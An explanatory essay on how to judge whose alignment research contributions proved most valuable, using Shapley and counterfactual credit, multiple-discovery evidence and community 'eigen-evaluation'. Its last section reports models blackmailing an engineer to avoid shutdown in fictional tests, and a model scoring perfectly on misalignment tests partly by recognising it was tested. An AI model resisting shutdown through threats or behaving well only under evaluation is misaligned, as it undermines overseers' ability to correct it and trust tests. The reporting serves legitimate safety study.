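# Measuring whose contributions to alignment research have proven most valuable

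## What is being measured and why it is disputed

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. The problem is still open, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People who fund and staff the field often say that a few researchers, or a few ideas, account for most of its value. That belief influences a good deal of funding and many careers. So far it rests on judgement, because the outcome that would confirm or refute it has not happened yet.

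The main kinds of alignment research are these:

- Training methods shape how a model behaves. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer.
- Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal components to find out how it arrives at its outputs.
- Evaluations test what a model can do and whether it misbehaves.
- Scalable oversight is the supervision of systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task in hand, for instance by having one AI system check another. There is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a scheme in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).
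- Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of what it means for a system to hold beliefs, have goals and act on them.

Alignment research is a young field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that maximises paperclips in a 2003 paper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for alignment research at Berkeley in 2016. Most academics dismissed alignment as fringe until quite recently, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts a few dozen people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 of them did technical work, up from 300 in 2022.

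People disagree about how many of those 600 do *alignment* research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers any technical work meant to stop future AI systems from doing large unintended harm. That includes "control", the attempt to get useful work out of a model that may be misaligned while preventing it from sabotaging anything. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett's *PSA* (2026) uses a much narrower definition, work aimed directly at aligning superintelligent systems, and lists only two organisations, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. A commenter who replied to them counted a few hundred people, expecting much of what researchers learn from today's models to still matter for stronger ones.

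How the field is defined changes the answer to the main question. If five people had produced half of all the value, they would be a quarter of a field of twenty, which is unremarkable, but less than 1% of a field of 600.

### One claim, two policies

Statements of the claim vary widely in strength. 80,000 Hours says only that talent in general is often "heavy-tailed" (roughly, that a small top fraction holds a large share of the total). A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* went much further, guessing, with a "maybe", that impact might differ by four or more orders of magnitude (a factor of at least ten thousand) among technical researchers whom one would describe in the same glowing terms. The commenter's example of someone at the top was Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Neither statement comes with a measurement of alignment research.

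People who accept some version of the claim go on to recommend opposite things.

If a few people will matter enormously and nobody can identify them at the start, one sensible policy is to recruit many people, train them and see who does well. Several organisations already work at that scale. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time jobs in AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that if the courses made each of these workers just 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. This estimate treats all careers as about equally valuable. On the strong version of the claim, though, a hundred extra careers could be worth a huge amount or next to nothing, depending on whose they are.

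The other policy, which the researcher Richard Ngo has defended, is to seek out only the very best people and spend little on anyone else. Its supporters worry about the harms of recruiting widely. In 2023 MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors, listed the objections it was hearing: that such programmes produce more aspirants than there are jobs, that some recruits end up making AI more capable instead of safer, and that too many naive or deferential newcomers make the field's thinking worse. MATS took these concerns seriously but thought them manageable. The narrow policy is also difficult because someone has to recognise the very best people. *You don't need to be a genius to be in AI safety research* objects that people who say they are looking for "geniuses" leave it unclear what they are measuring.

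### Who needs an answer

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Its capacity-building team pays for courses, fellowships and events that bring people into the field. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025 and has a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking staff, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by one of its members. The right split of that money between widening the field and supporting a few established researchers depends on how much researchers differ in the value of their contributions.

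The team's own evidence does not answer that question. In 2023 it surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and 60% of them named a programme it funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. The team warns in its post that the sample was ad hoc and that respondents may have had the funder's grantees in mind because the funder was asking. The survey also gives every respondent equal weight. If a few people produce most of the value, how those few entered the field matters most, and an average over 329 careers can easily hide it.

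Funders also choose between topics. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024) reports that funders of independent researchers told MATS they would rather see more proposals on a few promising existing directions than many speculative new ones. That preference is sound if value comes from steady work on known agendas, but funders could miss much of the value if most of it comes from the rare new agenda.

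Training programmes have to balance finding people against developing them. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, some of whom suggested replacing months-long fellowships with four-week work trials. This would let an organisation screen four to five times as many candidates, but it would lose the research that fellows now produce. Short trials look better the more unequal the candidates are, provided that four weeks is long enough to tell them apart.

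Hiring teams already behave as though the differences are large. The interviewees described a shortage of senior people able to supervise juniors, so organisations hire only people who need little supervision, and they trust the word of a respected colleague over interviews or even publications. It is unclear whether the people they turn away are much worse. According to 80,000 Hours, there is often a significant gap between the best candidate for a job and the second best, but a commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* argued that an organisation that picks one person out of 300 to 500 applicants may well pass over many who are just as capable. Both claims are impressions, and testing them would require tracking the rejected candidates.

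The question also matters to researchers choosing what to work on. Most technical teams now want people who can run experiments quickly on an established agenda. But a majority of the technical organisations that MATS Research interviewed expect people who invent new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. A junior researcher who thinks a few ideas account for most of the value has reason to try something new, even though it will probably fail, while one who thinks the value is spread fairly evenly would do better to join a productive team.

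### Why nobody can look up the answer

Medicine has the same problem in a milder form. The developers of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks may back it early on because they know it lowers blood pressure. Later they run a trial, follow two groups of patients for some years and count the heart attacks. The count is the *ground truth*, the outcome that settles how valuable the drug was. Blood pressure is a *proxy*, something measurable used in place of what one cares about. An *ex ante* judgement of the drug is made before the trial, from what its developers could know at the time, and an *ex post* judgement is made afterwards, from what happened.

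The two judgements can disagree without anyone having made a mistake, since a drug with excellent early results is worth testing even if it then fails. The proxy can also mislead. A drug might lower blood pressure without preventing any heart attacks, which people would learn from the trial.

The ground truth for a contribution to alignment research would be whether it helped make highly capable AI safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that this cannot be tested directly, because researchers cannot safely put a very advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it misbehaves. They study proxies instead, such as tests of honesty, readings of a model's internal states, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how far the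 results apply to the very advanced system, and there is no clear standard for that judgment.

Other sciences make bad judgements too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. The mistake was tolerable because later work corrected it. In alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned system before anyone noticed the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that alignment research might at any given moment be mostly correct or mostly incorrect, and that researchers may be unable to tell which. If so, a current list of the field's greatest contributions could include a fair number of mistakes.

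That argument is most persuasive for systems far beyond human ability. With present models there is some feedback, because a company can see whether a new training method makes its model follow instructions better. Commenters on *PSA* disagreed about how far such results apply to stronger systems. Some held that methods which work now may work only because today's models are weak. If so, a ranking based on these results measures only usefulness to current products. The commenter who counted a few hundred alignment researchers expected many of the techniques to remain important. If that is right, results from today's models are a usable proxy, and a rough ranking of contributions is already possible. Only experience with much more capable systems would settle the disagreement.

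Even people who knew all of a contribution's effects might not agree on its value. Richard Ngo (2024) points out in *Defining alignment research* that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good because they disagree about which dangers are likely. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more of the existing research they tend to regard as useless or harmful. One expert can therefore rank a result among the most valuable while another considers it harmful.

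### Who contributed most, and how unequally

The claim that a few people account for most of the value mixes two questions, who contributed most (the ranking) and how large a share of the total the top contributors produced (the spread). Either can be known without the other. A list of runners in finishing order, without their times, gives the ranking but not the spread. Someone who knows the rules of a lottery knows that nearly all the prize money will go to a few tickets, but not which ones.

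Harmful contributions make it awkward even to define how value is spread among contributors. If three people contribute 10, 5 and minus 9 units of value, the total is 6, and the top person's share is 167%.

*How much does performance differ between people?* (Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, 2021) distinguishes how much people's results differ in hindsight from how much the best available predictions of those results differ. The predictions matter for outreach because recruiters have to choose whom to approach before the results are known. Daniel and Todd argue that if recruiters can identify unusually valuable people in advance, they should probably target their efforts more narrowly.

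Suppose that 200 people apply to a training programme, and that one of them will produce as much value as the other 199 combined. If the selectors cannot tell applicants apart, expanding from 100 places to 200 doubles the expected value. If they can rank applicants perfectly, a single place captures half the value, 100 places capture about three quarters, and the next 100 add only the last quarter. Applicants' contributions are just as unequal in both cases, so inequality alone does not justify either a large programme or a small one. The choice also depends on how well the selectors can predict those contributions in advance.

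The little evidence on that point comes from the selectors themselves. MATS wrote in 2023 that two months is sometimes too short to identify the truly promising researchers, and gave this as a reason for its four-month extension. Two years later, MATS Research's interviewees said that three-month projects often failed to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. These selectors had watched the candidates work for weeks, which gave them far more evidence than a recruiter has when deciding whom to approach.

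## What it means for a contribution to be valuable

Judging which alignment researchers contributed most requires deciding what to count. A researcher's *output* is what they produced, such as papers, code or trained students. The *outcome* is what followed from it, such as a company changing how it trains its models. Output is easier to count, but a long list of papers may have changed nothing. Outcomes are closer to what funders want, but most have several causes, so someone has to decide how much credit each cause deserves.

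There are two main ways to define the value of a contribution. Its *counterfactual value* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, averages the value each person adds by joining the group over every order in which the group could have formed.

### One result, two researchers

Suppose that a result is worth 100 units and that two researchers, A and B, might find it.

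If either A or B could find the result alone, removing one of them changes nothing because the other still finds it, so each has a counterfactual value of 0. The Shapley value averages what each person adds across the two orders in which they could join the project. Whoever joins first adds 100 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 50.

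If the result needs both of them, removing either one loses all of it. Each therefore has a counterfactual value of 100, and the two values add up to 200 for a result worth 100. Whoever joins second adds the whole 100, so the Shapley values are again 50 each.

Now suppose that A finds the result today, that B would have found it two years later, and that each year of delay reduces its value by 10. Without A, the result would have been worth 80 instead of 100, so A's counterfactual value is 20 and B's is 0. A adds 100 when joining first and 20 when joining second, so A's Shapley value is the average, 60. B adds 80 when joining first and nothing when joining second, so B's Shapley value is 40.

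| | Counterfactual value (A, B) | Sum | Shapley value (A, B) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either could find it alone | 0, 0 | 0 | 50, 50 | 100 |
| Both are needed | 100, 100 | 200 | 50, 50 | 100 |
| B would be two years later | 20, 0 | 20 | 60, 40 | 100 |

A's Shapley value is 50 whether A is dispensable or indispensable, so an employer who wants to know how much A's departure would matter needs the counterfactual value instead. But counterfactual values can't be used to work out shares, since here they add up to 0, 200 or 20 for the same result. Measuring what share of the field's value the top researchers produced therefore requires a rule under which the shares add up to the whole.

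The choice of measure can also change who ranks first. Suppose B is still two years behind A, and they have two colleagues, C and D. C found a result worth 30 that nobody else would have found, and D wrote ten papers that nobody used. D ranks first on output, A on outcome and Shapley value, and C on counterfactual value, with 30 to A's 20. B, who never published anything, ranks above C on Shapley value, with 40 to C's 30.

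### The case for Shapley values and the objections

Nuño Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that people trying to do good should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual value. In one of his examples, twenty people can either join a project worth 100 that fails if anyone drops out, or each do separate work worth 10. Each participant in the project has a counterfactual value of 100, so twenty people who maximise counterfactual value all join and produce 100 in total. The Shapley value of joining is only 5, so people who maximise Shapley value work separately and produce 200.

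Sempere also dislikes the way credit can depend on timing. A donor who waits until everyone else has committed, and then supplies the last missing piece, can claim the entire result. He asks for a rule with four properties: the credit adds up to the total, equivalent people get equal credit, it does not matter who came first (formally, credit for two steps together is the sum of the credit for each), and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. Only the Shapley value has all four. For person *i* in a group *N* of *n* people, it is

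$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *v*(*S*) is what the subgroup *S* would have produced by itself. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

The formula needs three values of *v* for two researchers and more than a billion for thirty. Sampling can reduce the arithmetic, but nearly all of those values are for groups that never existed, so someone has to guess them.

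A more serious problem is that the answer depends on what counts as a single member of the group. Sempere gives the example of a charity whose reminders lead another 500,000 people to get vaccines supplied by a government. If the government is one party, the charity gets credit for half of them, or 250,000. If the government is ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000, even though the campaign is the same. The same problem arises for an interpretability result that needed both the researchers and the company that trained the model. The researchers, taken as one party, get half the credit if the company is also one party, but about 2% if the company is counted as forty indispensable employees. So someone could make the field's value look more or less concentrated by redrawing the list of contributors.

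Shapley values also give credit to people who did nothing. Suppose an organisation creates a job worth 100, and three equally good applicants with no other plans apply for it. The organisation gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.33, including the two it turned away. This split may fairly describe their bargaining power, but it is an odd measure of who contributed.

The objection that matters most to funders is that splitting credit can lead to bad decisions. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. Either can do 10 units of good alone, or they can jointly pay for a project worth 15. If both are still deciding, they should act separately, for a total of 20. But if the first donor has already paid into the joint project and cannot get the money back, the second can either complete it, for a total of 15, or do something else, for a total of 10. A second donor who counts only half of the 15 will compare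 7.5 with 10 and wrongly abandon the joint project. The philosopher Derek Parfit made much the same argument against the view that each participant in a joint effort does an equal share of the good.

Defenders of Shapley values reply that commitments like this one should be treated as fixed. Only the second donor is then still deciding, and with only one donor deciding, the Shapley and counterfactual values are the same. They add that large funders' decisions are rarely fixed in this way, because funders respond to one another's grants year after year. That is a good reason for funders to coordinate, but a funder considering one more grant still needs to know how much the money would add, given what everyone else is going to do.

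### Would someone else have found it?

Estimating a contribution's counterfactual value requires guessing what would have happened without it. The history of science offers some evidence, because scientists often make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) took such cases to suggest that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are paying attention to the problem. He had gone further in 1961, when he proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiple. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. By the time they became known after his death, other people had made them again.

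A researcher can be replaceable on every result and still be worth much more than most colleagues. Merton thought that a genius's discoveries would eventually have been made without the genius, but that it would have taken a considerable number of people to make them. In the terms of the example above, a researcher who makes ten discoveries, each worth 100 and each two years before anyone else, has a counterfactual value of 200.

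Merton also pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed. If a funder backs only one team per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery that looked inevitable may happen much later or not at all. A second discovery can also be useful, because scientists sometimes overlook a published finding until somebody makes it again, and independent agreement is a reason to believe it.

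Later researchers have looked for multiple discoveries on a larger scale than Merton, who had 264 cases. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton spent a decade collecting 1,434. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, instead used citations to find papers that displace an earlier one, meaning that later researchers cite the new paper without the old one. They took 12,564 influential papers of this kind and treated those that displaced the same predecessor as versions of one discovery. A few discoveries had many versions and most had few, a much more uneven pattern than Merton's mathematical model implied. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, though funding and collaboration affect how and when they come. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion, because two papers can displace the same predecessor even if they solve different problems or one team had read the other's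 paper.

Closer evidence comes from structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit each structure in a shared database, which keeps it hidden until about the time of publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these deposits to identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams had finished the same structure without knowing about each other. These races involved about 5% of all projects. The winner's counterfactual value was small in these cases because the other team had already finished. The share of replaceable projects was at least about 5%, since this figure leaves out projects that somebody else would have completed a year or two later.

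The losing team's paper received 44% of the two papers' combined citations, which is closer to an equal Shapley split than to winner-takes-all. Reputation also affected the split. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations, while an obscure lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

The credit that scientists give one another is not designed to measure value. The algorithm in *Collective credit allocation in science* (Shen and Barabási, 2014) can identify which coauthors of a Nobel-winning paper the community credits with the discovery, but it captures only the community's perception. Credit also influences what people choose to work on. *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* (Kleinberg and Oren) shows mathematically that, because of this influence, giving some questions or researchers more credit than they deserve can make a community more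 productive.

How far this applies to alignment research is uncertain. A protein has one correct structure, but many alignment problems are open-ended, and two teams that start from the same question may get different results. The field is also small. If only two or three people pursue an agenda, there may be nobody else who would have reached the same result two years later. Researchers are probably much easier to replace on a crowded topic than on a neglected one, so a researcher's counterfactual value depends partly on what others have chosen to work on.

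### Founders, mentors, critics and tool builders

Some of the most important contributions enable other people's work. Suppose that ten researchers each produce a result worth 10 in a field that would not exist without its founder. The founder has a counterfactual value of 100 and a Shapley value of 50, while each researcher has a counterfactual value of 10 and a Shapley value of 5. If somebody else would have started the field a few years later, and the delay would have lost 30 of that value, the founder's counterfactual value drops to 30 and the Shapley value to about 27. The founder still ranks first on both measures, but the size of the lead depends on how long the delay would have been.

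Crediting mentors for their students' work can lead to double counting. If a student would produce research worth 70 alone and 100 with a mentor's help, the mentor's counterfactual value is 30, minus the value of any research the mentor gave up to help. But a course, a fellowship and a mentor may all have been necessary for the same career. Each then gets counterfactual credit for the whole career, and adding up the credit counts one career three times. The estimate that BlueDot's courses are responsible for nearly 100 careers is counterfactual in this way, so it would be a mistake to add it to similar figures from other programmes.

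A critic who talks a team out of a harmful project leaves almost nothing to measure, because the only output may be a conversation and the result is that nothing happens. If the project would have done 30 units of harm, the critic's counterfactual value is 30 and the team's is 0. Their Shapley values are 15 and minus 15, which add up to the actual total of zero. Both calculations assume the critic was right. A critic who stops a good project does just as much damage, and that damage is just as hard to see.

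A tool's value can be estimated partly from how many people use it. In *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work*, Sempere rated Ozzie Gooen's posts and projects on forecasting and related subjects one by one. He judged that Guesstimate, a tool for making estimates under uncertainty, was worth more than everything else on the list combined, and somewhere between 10 and more than 100 times as much as a particularly valuable paper. Early posts that sketched the idea for the tool had attracted few upvotes. To reach his estimate, Sempere guessed what an average model built with Guesstimate was worth and multiplied by the more than 17,000 models that people had made. The count is solid, but the result depends mostly on the guess, and Gooen objected that Sempere had not interviewed anyone about the results. Sempere found the value of Gooen's community-building posts harder to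 judge because he had no comparable number to start from.

### Results found by AI agents

AI agents can now do some research with little human help, including some alignment research. Mathematicians have argued most about who deserves the credit. In May 2026 OpenAI released a disproof, found by one of its models, of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The paper's only listed author was "OpenAI". Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected when the blog singled out the employees who had prompted the model and checked the proof, because he regarded the result as an achievement of the whole company. The post accepts his view in that case and compares the result to the physics paper on the Higgs boson, which credits nearly three thousand people. But it recommends treating a model as a tool once the company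 has released it, and leaving the company off the list of authors.

This is again the problem of who counts as a member of the group. Suppose that a result needs a company's model and someone to apply it to the question, and that any of three people would have done that. As in the hiring example, the company gets 75 and each possible user gets 8.33. If only one person would have thought of the question, that person and the company get 50 each. If the model counts as merely a tool, like a pencil, its maker is not a member of the group and that person gets all 100.

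Cost also matters, because it determines how many other people could have done the same thing. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a later announcement in which OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. When anyone can buy a result for a few hundred dollars, the person who orders it adds little counterfactual value beyond choosing the question and getting there first. More of the human contribution then lies in checking the result and explaining it. Scientific American reported that mathematicians who went through the nearly 250-page paper on the ten results were frustrated by its lack of academic rigour.

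OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on a result about the equations of fluid motion, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been doing closely related work, and Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had got its research direction from them. The answer would change how credit is divided. If OpenAI came to the direction independently, the two groups were rivals, and OpenAI's counterfactual value is the time it saved. If the direction came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, they supplied a necessary part of the result.

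Much of the public argument is about responsibility instead of value. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) argues that AI agents cannot be authors because they cannot be morally responsible for their work, and that the scientists who use them must supervise them, disclose what they did and answer for the results. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, also recommends refusing authorship to AI systems, according to The Next Web. OpenAI took the opposite position when it announced the ten results. It accepted responsibility for their correctness but said that claiming human authorship of a wholly AI-generated proof would be a misrepresentation (quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*).

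One reader of that blog replied that credit should go to whoever will take the blame. This rule is appealing for bylines because it gives someone a reason to check the work. But it fails as a measure of value, since a scientist can be fully accountable for a result and have contributed only one sentence to it.

### Harm and hindsight

A contribution has negative value if the world would have been better off without it. An alignment result might give false reassurance about a dangerous model, draw people away from better work, or make AI more capable sooner than anyone can make it safe. The usual defence against the last charge is that somebody else would have done the work anyway. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate and release a powerful language model. The first release does all the damage, which is 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual value is zero, since the other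 nine would have gone ahead, but each person's Shapley value is minus 1 million. The defence therefore works if we measure counterfactual value but not if we measure Shapley value, and the dispute over whether RLHF did more harm than good depends partly on which measure we use.

A grant can be a good decision and still have a bad result. Suppose a funder is choosing between a project that will certainly produce 30 units of value and one with a 1 in 20 chance of producing 1,000 and otherwise nothing. The risky project produces 50 on average, so it is the better choice *ex ante*, even though it will usually look like a waste of money *ex post*. Gooen similarly argued that the small posts Sempere had rated as nearly worthless were experiments, each with some chance of opening up a new line of work.

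Even a long record may not separate good judgement from luck. A funder who backs twenty independent projects with those odds has more than a one-in-three chance that all of them will fail. A reviewer who looked only at the results would then rank that funder below one who took the certain 30 every time.

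## Judging research before the final outcome is known

People who judge alignment research have to do so without knowing which projects worked, whereas a funder who backs twenty risky projects eventually finds out. *How do we know that "good research" is good?* (Ruby, 2024), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes what they rely on instead.

### Two ways to judge research

The argument starts from the premise that there are two main ways to know that research is good. The first, *direct evaluation*, is to see whether the research achieves something people wanted. A method for calculating orbits is good if it correctly predicts where satellites will go, and research on superconductors is good if it leads to materials that superconduct at higher temperatures. The second, *community evaluation*, is to see whether researchers agree that the work is good. Ruby calls this "eigen-evaluation"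 after a piece of mathematics explained below.

The same research can go through both, as a new drug does before and after its trial.

The second premise is that nobody has aligned a superintelligent system, so contributions can't yet be judged by whether they helped to align one. Only community evaluation is available. Anyone who calls a piece of alignment research good is predicting that it will help, and anyone who calls a researcher good is predicting that much of that person's work will. Careful debate may improve these predictions, but it can't confirm them.

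Direct evaluation is already possible for the narrower goal of making present models follow instructions.

Agreement can still be good evidence, depending on how researchers reach it. Suppose nine researchers each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a method will work. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If eight of them follow the ninth, all nine agree, but they are right only 70% of the time. Ruby thinks community evaluation works best when people contribute their own judgements, and gets worse as popularity and deference take over. Some deference is unavoidable because nobody can check everything. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt advises researchers to assume they already defer on many important questions, find out where, and gradually start investigating those questions themselves.

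### Reputation as a calculation

Community evaluation gives some people's opinions more weight than others. Praise from a leading figure persuades more people, and leading figures got their position because other people praised their work. Ruby compares this circularity to PageRank, the method Google built its search engine on.

PageRank treats a web page as important if other important pages link to it. In *Eigenmorality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains how to resolve the circularity in this definition. Every page starts with the same amount of credit and passes its credit along its links, and the process repeats until the amounts stop changing. The result is called an eigenvector, hence "eigen-evaluation". *EigenBench* (2025) describes other systems that use the same mathematics to rate academic journals by their citations and computers in a network by their trustworthiness.

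The method works in the same way for researchers. Suppose that a field has three members:

- A gives 0.8 of its esteem to B and 0.2 to C.
- B gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to C.
- C gives 0.5 to each of the others.

In each round, a researcher's new weight is the esteem received from the others, multiplied by the weight of whoever gave it:

$$w_j^{\text{new}}=\sum_i w_i\,e_{ij}$$

where *w* is a researcher's weight and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of esteem that researcher *i* gives to researcher *j*.

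| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After one round | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| After two rounds | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| After three rounds | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Final weights | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

A's final weight, for example, is 0.9 × 0.4225 from B plus 0.5 × 0.1315 from C, which comes to 0.446.

This calculation doesn't measure whether anyone's work is useful. If C's research were the only work of the three that ever helped to make AI safe, C's weight would still be 0.13. Usefulness can affect the result only by changing the votes. If C's work impressed A and B and they began to split their esteem evenly, all three would have a weight of one third.

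The result also depends on the details of the method. Aaronson thought of using it to measure how moral people are, counting people as moral if they cooperate with other moral people. He imagined a society where 98% of people are kind to one another and cruel to the remaining 2%, who are kind only among themselves. The calculation rates the 98% as almost perfectly good and the 2% as almost perfectly evil.

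The way approval is counted can reverse a ranking even when the opinions are much the same. For example, a field of 100 researchers might be divided into schools of 98 and 2 that dismiss each other's work. If approval simply adds up, as in Aaronson's version, the large school gets nearly all the weight. But if each researcher has a fixed amount of esteem to hand out, as in the example of A, B and C, and gives 1% of it to the other school, the two schools end up with equal total weight. Each member of the small school then has 49 times the weight of each member of the large one.

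Someone therefore has to decide which version gives sensible answers. Aaronson points out that Google's engineers needed some prior idea of importance to design and evaluate their rankings, but that the rankings were still extremely useful. For alignment research, the corresponding check would be the ground truth, which is missing.

### Agreement without deference

A commenter on the post objected that sound arguments can produce agreement without anyone considering who has the best reputation. If everyone in a room multiplies 67 by 23 in their head, some people will get it wrong, but they can follow someone else's working and correct themselves. Soon everyone agrees on 1,541.

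Ruby had been inclined to think that all group beliefs come from some kind of weighted voting. Ruby conceded that arithmetic plausibly doesn't need it, because each person can check the whole calculation, but doubted that alignment research could work like that. The commenter replied that arithmetic was the central example of what *would* work in alignment, and that if reputation dominates because the problems are hard and intermediate results are difficult to interpret, that is a failure of the field. Ruby agreed that this might be true, at least to some extent.

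Anyone with the right training can check parts of alignment research by verifying a proof, rerunning an experiment or looking for contradictions in a proposal. It is harder to judge how valuable a correct result is.

The theorems about power-seeking are a good example. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies optimal policies, the rules of behaviour that earn an AI agent the most reward possible. It proves that certain symmetries in the agent's environment are enough to make such policies tend to seek power. Readers can check the proof, but it does not settle what the theorems imply about the AI systems that companies train. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to using such theorems as evidence that AI may soon threaten humanity's survival.

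Alex Turner, the paper's first author, had already heard a similar complaint. In an online discussion, another researcher argued that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex and tells us little about systems that fall far short of it. Turner replied that a simplified model was a reasonable place to start. Turner later wrote that the critic had been right and that failing to listen had made the work much less valuable, though the theorems still showed something interesting. Turner estimated that thousands of hours had gone in the wrong direction.

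An argument changed Turner's mind, and reputation apparently had little to do with it, which supports the commenter. But the argument took a long time to work, and no calculation could have settled the dispute quickly, because the two researchers disagreed about which simplifications of a real AI system are harmless and had no such system to compare with the model. Disputes about the value of alignment research usually can't be settled by a quick calculation either.

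Another commenter added that reputation means different things in good and bad fields. Where people examine one another's work carefully, a high reputation is a rough record of arguments that survived. This fairly corrects the picture of A, B and C, in which the votes could come from anywhere. Careful scrutiny makes community evaluation more trustworthy, but the evaluation is still not direct, because even researchers who agreed for excellent reasons would not yet have seen their methods work on a superintelligent system.

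### Evidence from present models

Researchers can observe how their methods affect current models. Ruby acknowledges that these are real outcomes, but says their relevance to superintelligent AI is still a prediction. Such results are a proxy, like blood pressure in the heart drug example.

Counting such results as evidence about much stronger systems assumes that a method which improves present models' behavior in tests will also improve the behavior of much more capable models in the situations that matter. This involves two inferences, one from tests to other situations, which researchers can check today, and one from present models to stronger ones.

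*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Earlier research there had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team tried different ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

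Training the model on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well helped only a little. It helped much more when the AI in the examples also explained the ethical reasons for its choice. The team then tried a less direct approach, using conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
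|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods are equally good on these numbers, except that one needs far less text. Kutasov and colleagues then ran a separate automated audit for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, whereas the model trained on advice did best of those they compared. A ranking based only on the original tests would have rated a narrow fix as highly as a more general improvement.

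The same thing happened in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the tests, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 also got a perfect score on Anthropic's misalignment tests, partly because it could tell it was being tested.

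Other results also suggest that success on tests may not carry over to other situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common fixes can hide misbehaviour, which then reappears in particular contexts. Similar methods can also give different results at different companies. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training a model on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about well-behaved AIs. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two teams used different documents, models and tests, so their results do not strictly conflict, but together they make it harder to credit either team with a technique that works in general.

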